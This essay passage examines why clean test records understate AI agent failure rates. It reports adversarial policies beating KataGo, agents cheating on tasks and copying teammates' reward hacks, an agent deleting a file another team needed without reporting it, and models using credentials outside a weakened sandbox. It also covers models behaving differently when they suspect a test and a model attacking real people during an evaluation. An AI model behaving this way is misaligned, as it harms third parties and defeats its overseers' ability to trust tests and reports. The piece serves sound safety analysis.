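The rules of the board game Go are known and both players can see the whole board, so the only unknown part of a Go program's environment is its opponent. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is much stronger than any human player in normal games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs specifically to beat KataGo, and these won more than 97% of their games against it at superhuman settings.

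These adversaries win by leading KataGo into serious blunders, although they do not play Go well themselves. The same attack worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on the kind of position that the attack produces. From December 2022, 0.08% of its training games started from such positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers trained new adversaries against the strongest version from the end of 2023. One won 91% of its games with a different trick, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones. KataGo searched 512 steps per move in those games, and the trick works less well when it searches much further. Still, the defence had fixed some examples of a weakness but left others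 that an opponent could find.

KataGo's environment was adversarial, since an opponent can aim in every game for a position that hardly ever arises when KataGo plays itself. But the argument about n actions does not explain these losses, because both players in Go can see the whole board. A perfect player in a winning position would win against every opponent, so at least some of KataGo's blunders were avoidable. Its developers knew the rules exactly and could run as many games as their resources allowed, but they still did not find these weaknesses first.

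### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the failure rate is 0.03%, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 trials is about 5%, and it is lower if the rate is higher. A tester who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.03%. In general, the limit after n trials with no failures is about 3/n. A single failure in 10,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.047%.

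This calculation works for a model of any size because it doesn't use the model's weights. But it doesn't rule out many failures in heavy use. At a rate of 0.03%, an agent that performs a million tasks will fail about 300 times.

The result also applies only to situations drawn from the same distribution as the tests. If the distribution changes, but no situation is more than k times as common in use as it was in testing, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in testing. This follows from the same inequality that limits a quantilizer's expected cost. If k is 10, the limit rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. If k is more than about 3,300, the limit exceeds 100% and is uninformative. An opponent who can choose the situation may easily make k that large.

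No value of k is large enough for a situation that could never have occurred in the tests. If such situations make up 1% of use and the agent always fails in them, it will fail at least 1% of the time overall, and more tests of familiar situations would not reveal this.

In CoinRun, tests on ordinary levels can greatly underestimate how often an agent fails when the coin is moved. If an agent collected the coin in all 10,000 ordinary levels tested, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate in levels of that kind was at most 0.03%. The agent in the 2023 paper missed the coin in 41% of levels when coins were placed randomly.

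Repeating the same tests can also make a record look stronger than it is. A tester who runs 25 scenarios 400 times each has 10,000 results but has learned about only 25 scenarios. Even if those were a random sample and the agent never failed, it might still fail every time in 11% of all such scenarios, which is the 95% limit for 25 trials. The tester must also notice the failures that occur. If a check misses half of them at random, a clean record of 10,000 trials gives a 95% limit on the failure rate of 0.06% instead of 0.03%.

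### Cheating by current agents

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, by the AI security company Gray Swan, compares how often current AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan measured the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios, which it keeps private so that developers can't train models on them.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The same command would have been harmless if nobody had needed the file. An output guarantee that the agent only ever deletes files from that store would therefore not protect the other team.

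OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, states that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

The argument about n actions applies to all these models, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% matters a great deal to someone choosing an agent. However, neither figure predicts how often an agent will cheat in a particular job, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios rather than sampling them from any company's work. If a company's tasks did resemble the scenarios, even an agent with a 0.8% rate would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

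AISI has also found cheating in its cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models AISI examined took forbidden shortcuts, though nobody had told them to cheat. When asked about it afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. An AI monitor reviewed the records of what the models did and may have missed some cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower limits.

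An agent's cheating rate can also depend on the agents around it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models, in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the cheat had succeeded, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated.

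Catching the cheat gave only limited protection, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. Cheating also carried over to new tasks. Among agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who tested such agents one at a time might measure the cheating rate accurately for agents that work alone but get it badly wrong for teams, even though the weights are the same. One cheat in a team can also lead to many others, so the agents are not independent trials, and a long period without cheating is weaker evidence than it would be from the same number of agents working alone.

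### When an agent suspects a test

An agent may also behave differently because it thinks someone is testing it. Anthropic's newest models are a reason to take this possibility seriously. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that both models are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports on tests in which Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, released earlier in the year. The rate may have fallen because the newer model is more inclined to respect limits, or because it is better at recognising when it is being tested.

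In one test before its release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. This figure doesn't measure how often the model acted on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that comes closer to the effect on behaviour. Anthropic had an AI investigator examine the model's internal activity during behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the evidence connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

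Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how, or how much, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because without that information nobody can tell how much of the fall from 39% to 3.1% would carry over to real use. The awareness might even make some results look worse, for example if a model takes a risk because it believes nothing in the test is real.

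An agent must act with the same probabilities in two environments that look the same to it, as in the argument about n actions. This helps the tester, because an agent that cannot recognise a test cannot behave better in one. But if the agent can tell the difference, it could behave well in every test and still behave in any way elsewhere.

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs without a failure, but in 96% of them it suspects a test and is more careful for that reason. Only the other 400 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. No failures in 400 runs gives an upper limit of about 0.75% on the failure rate, which is 25 times higher than the limit for 10,000 runs. This assumes that the 400 runs are typical of real use, but the agent may not have suspected a test in them because they were unusually simple.

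Agents can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the incident by running simulated versions of the evaluation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so.

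A false belief about the environment doesn't fully explain the behaviour, however. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that nothing is real. This seems right, because if an agent behaves well only when it believes people could get hurt, its safety depends on that belief being correct, and nobody can guarantee this in an unfamiliar environment.

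Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses that agents left their test environments, and Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026) reports a similar disclosure by OpenAI. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because recent disclosures had made the company less certain. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limitations of its assessment: models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and some harmful behaviour may appear only in contexts that testers have not found.

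If a safety proof assumed that an agent would stay inside its test environment, a single departure would show that the proof did not apply to that agent. Like Spectre, though, these incidents do not make any valid theorem false.
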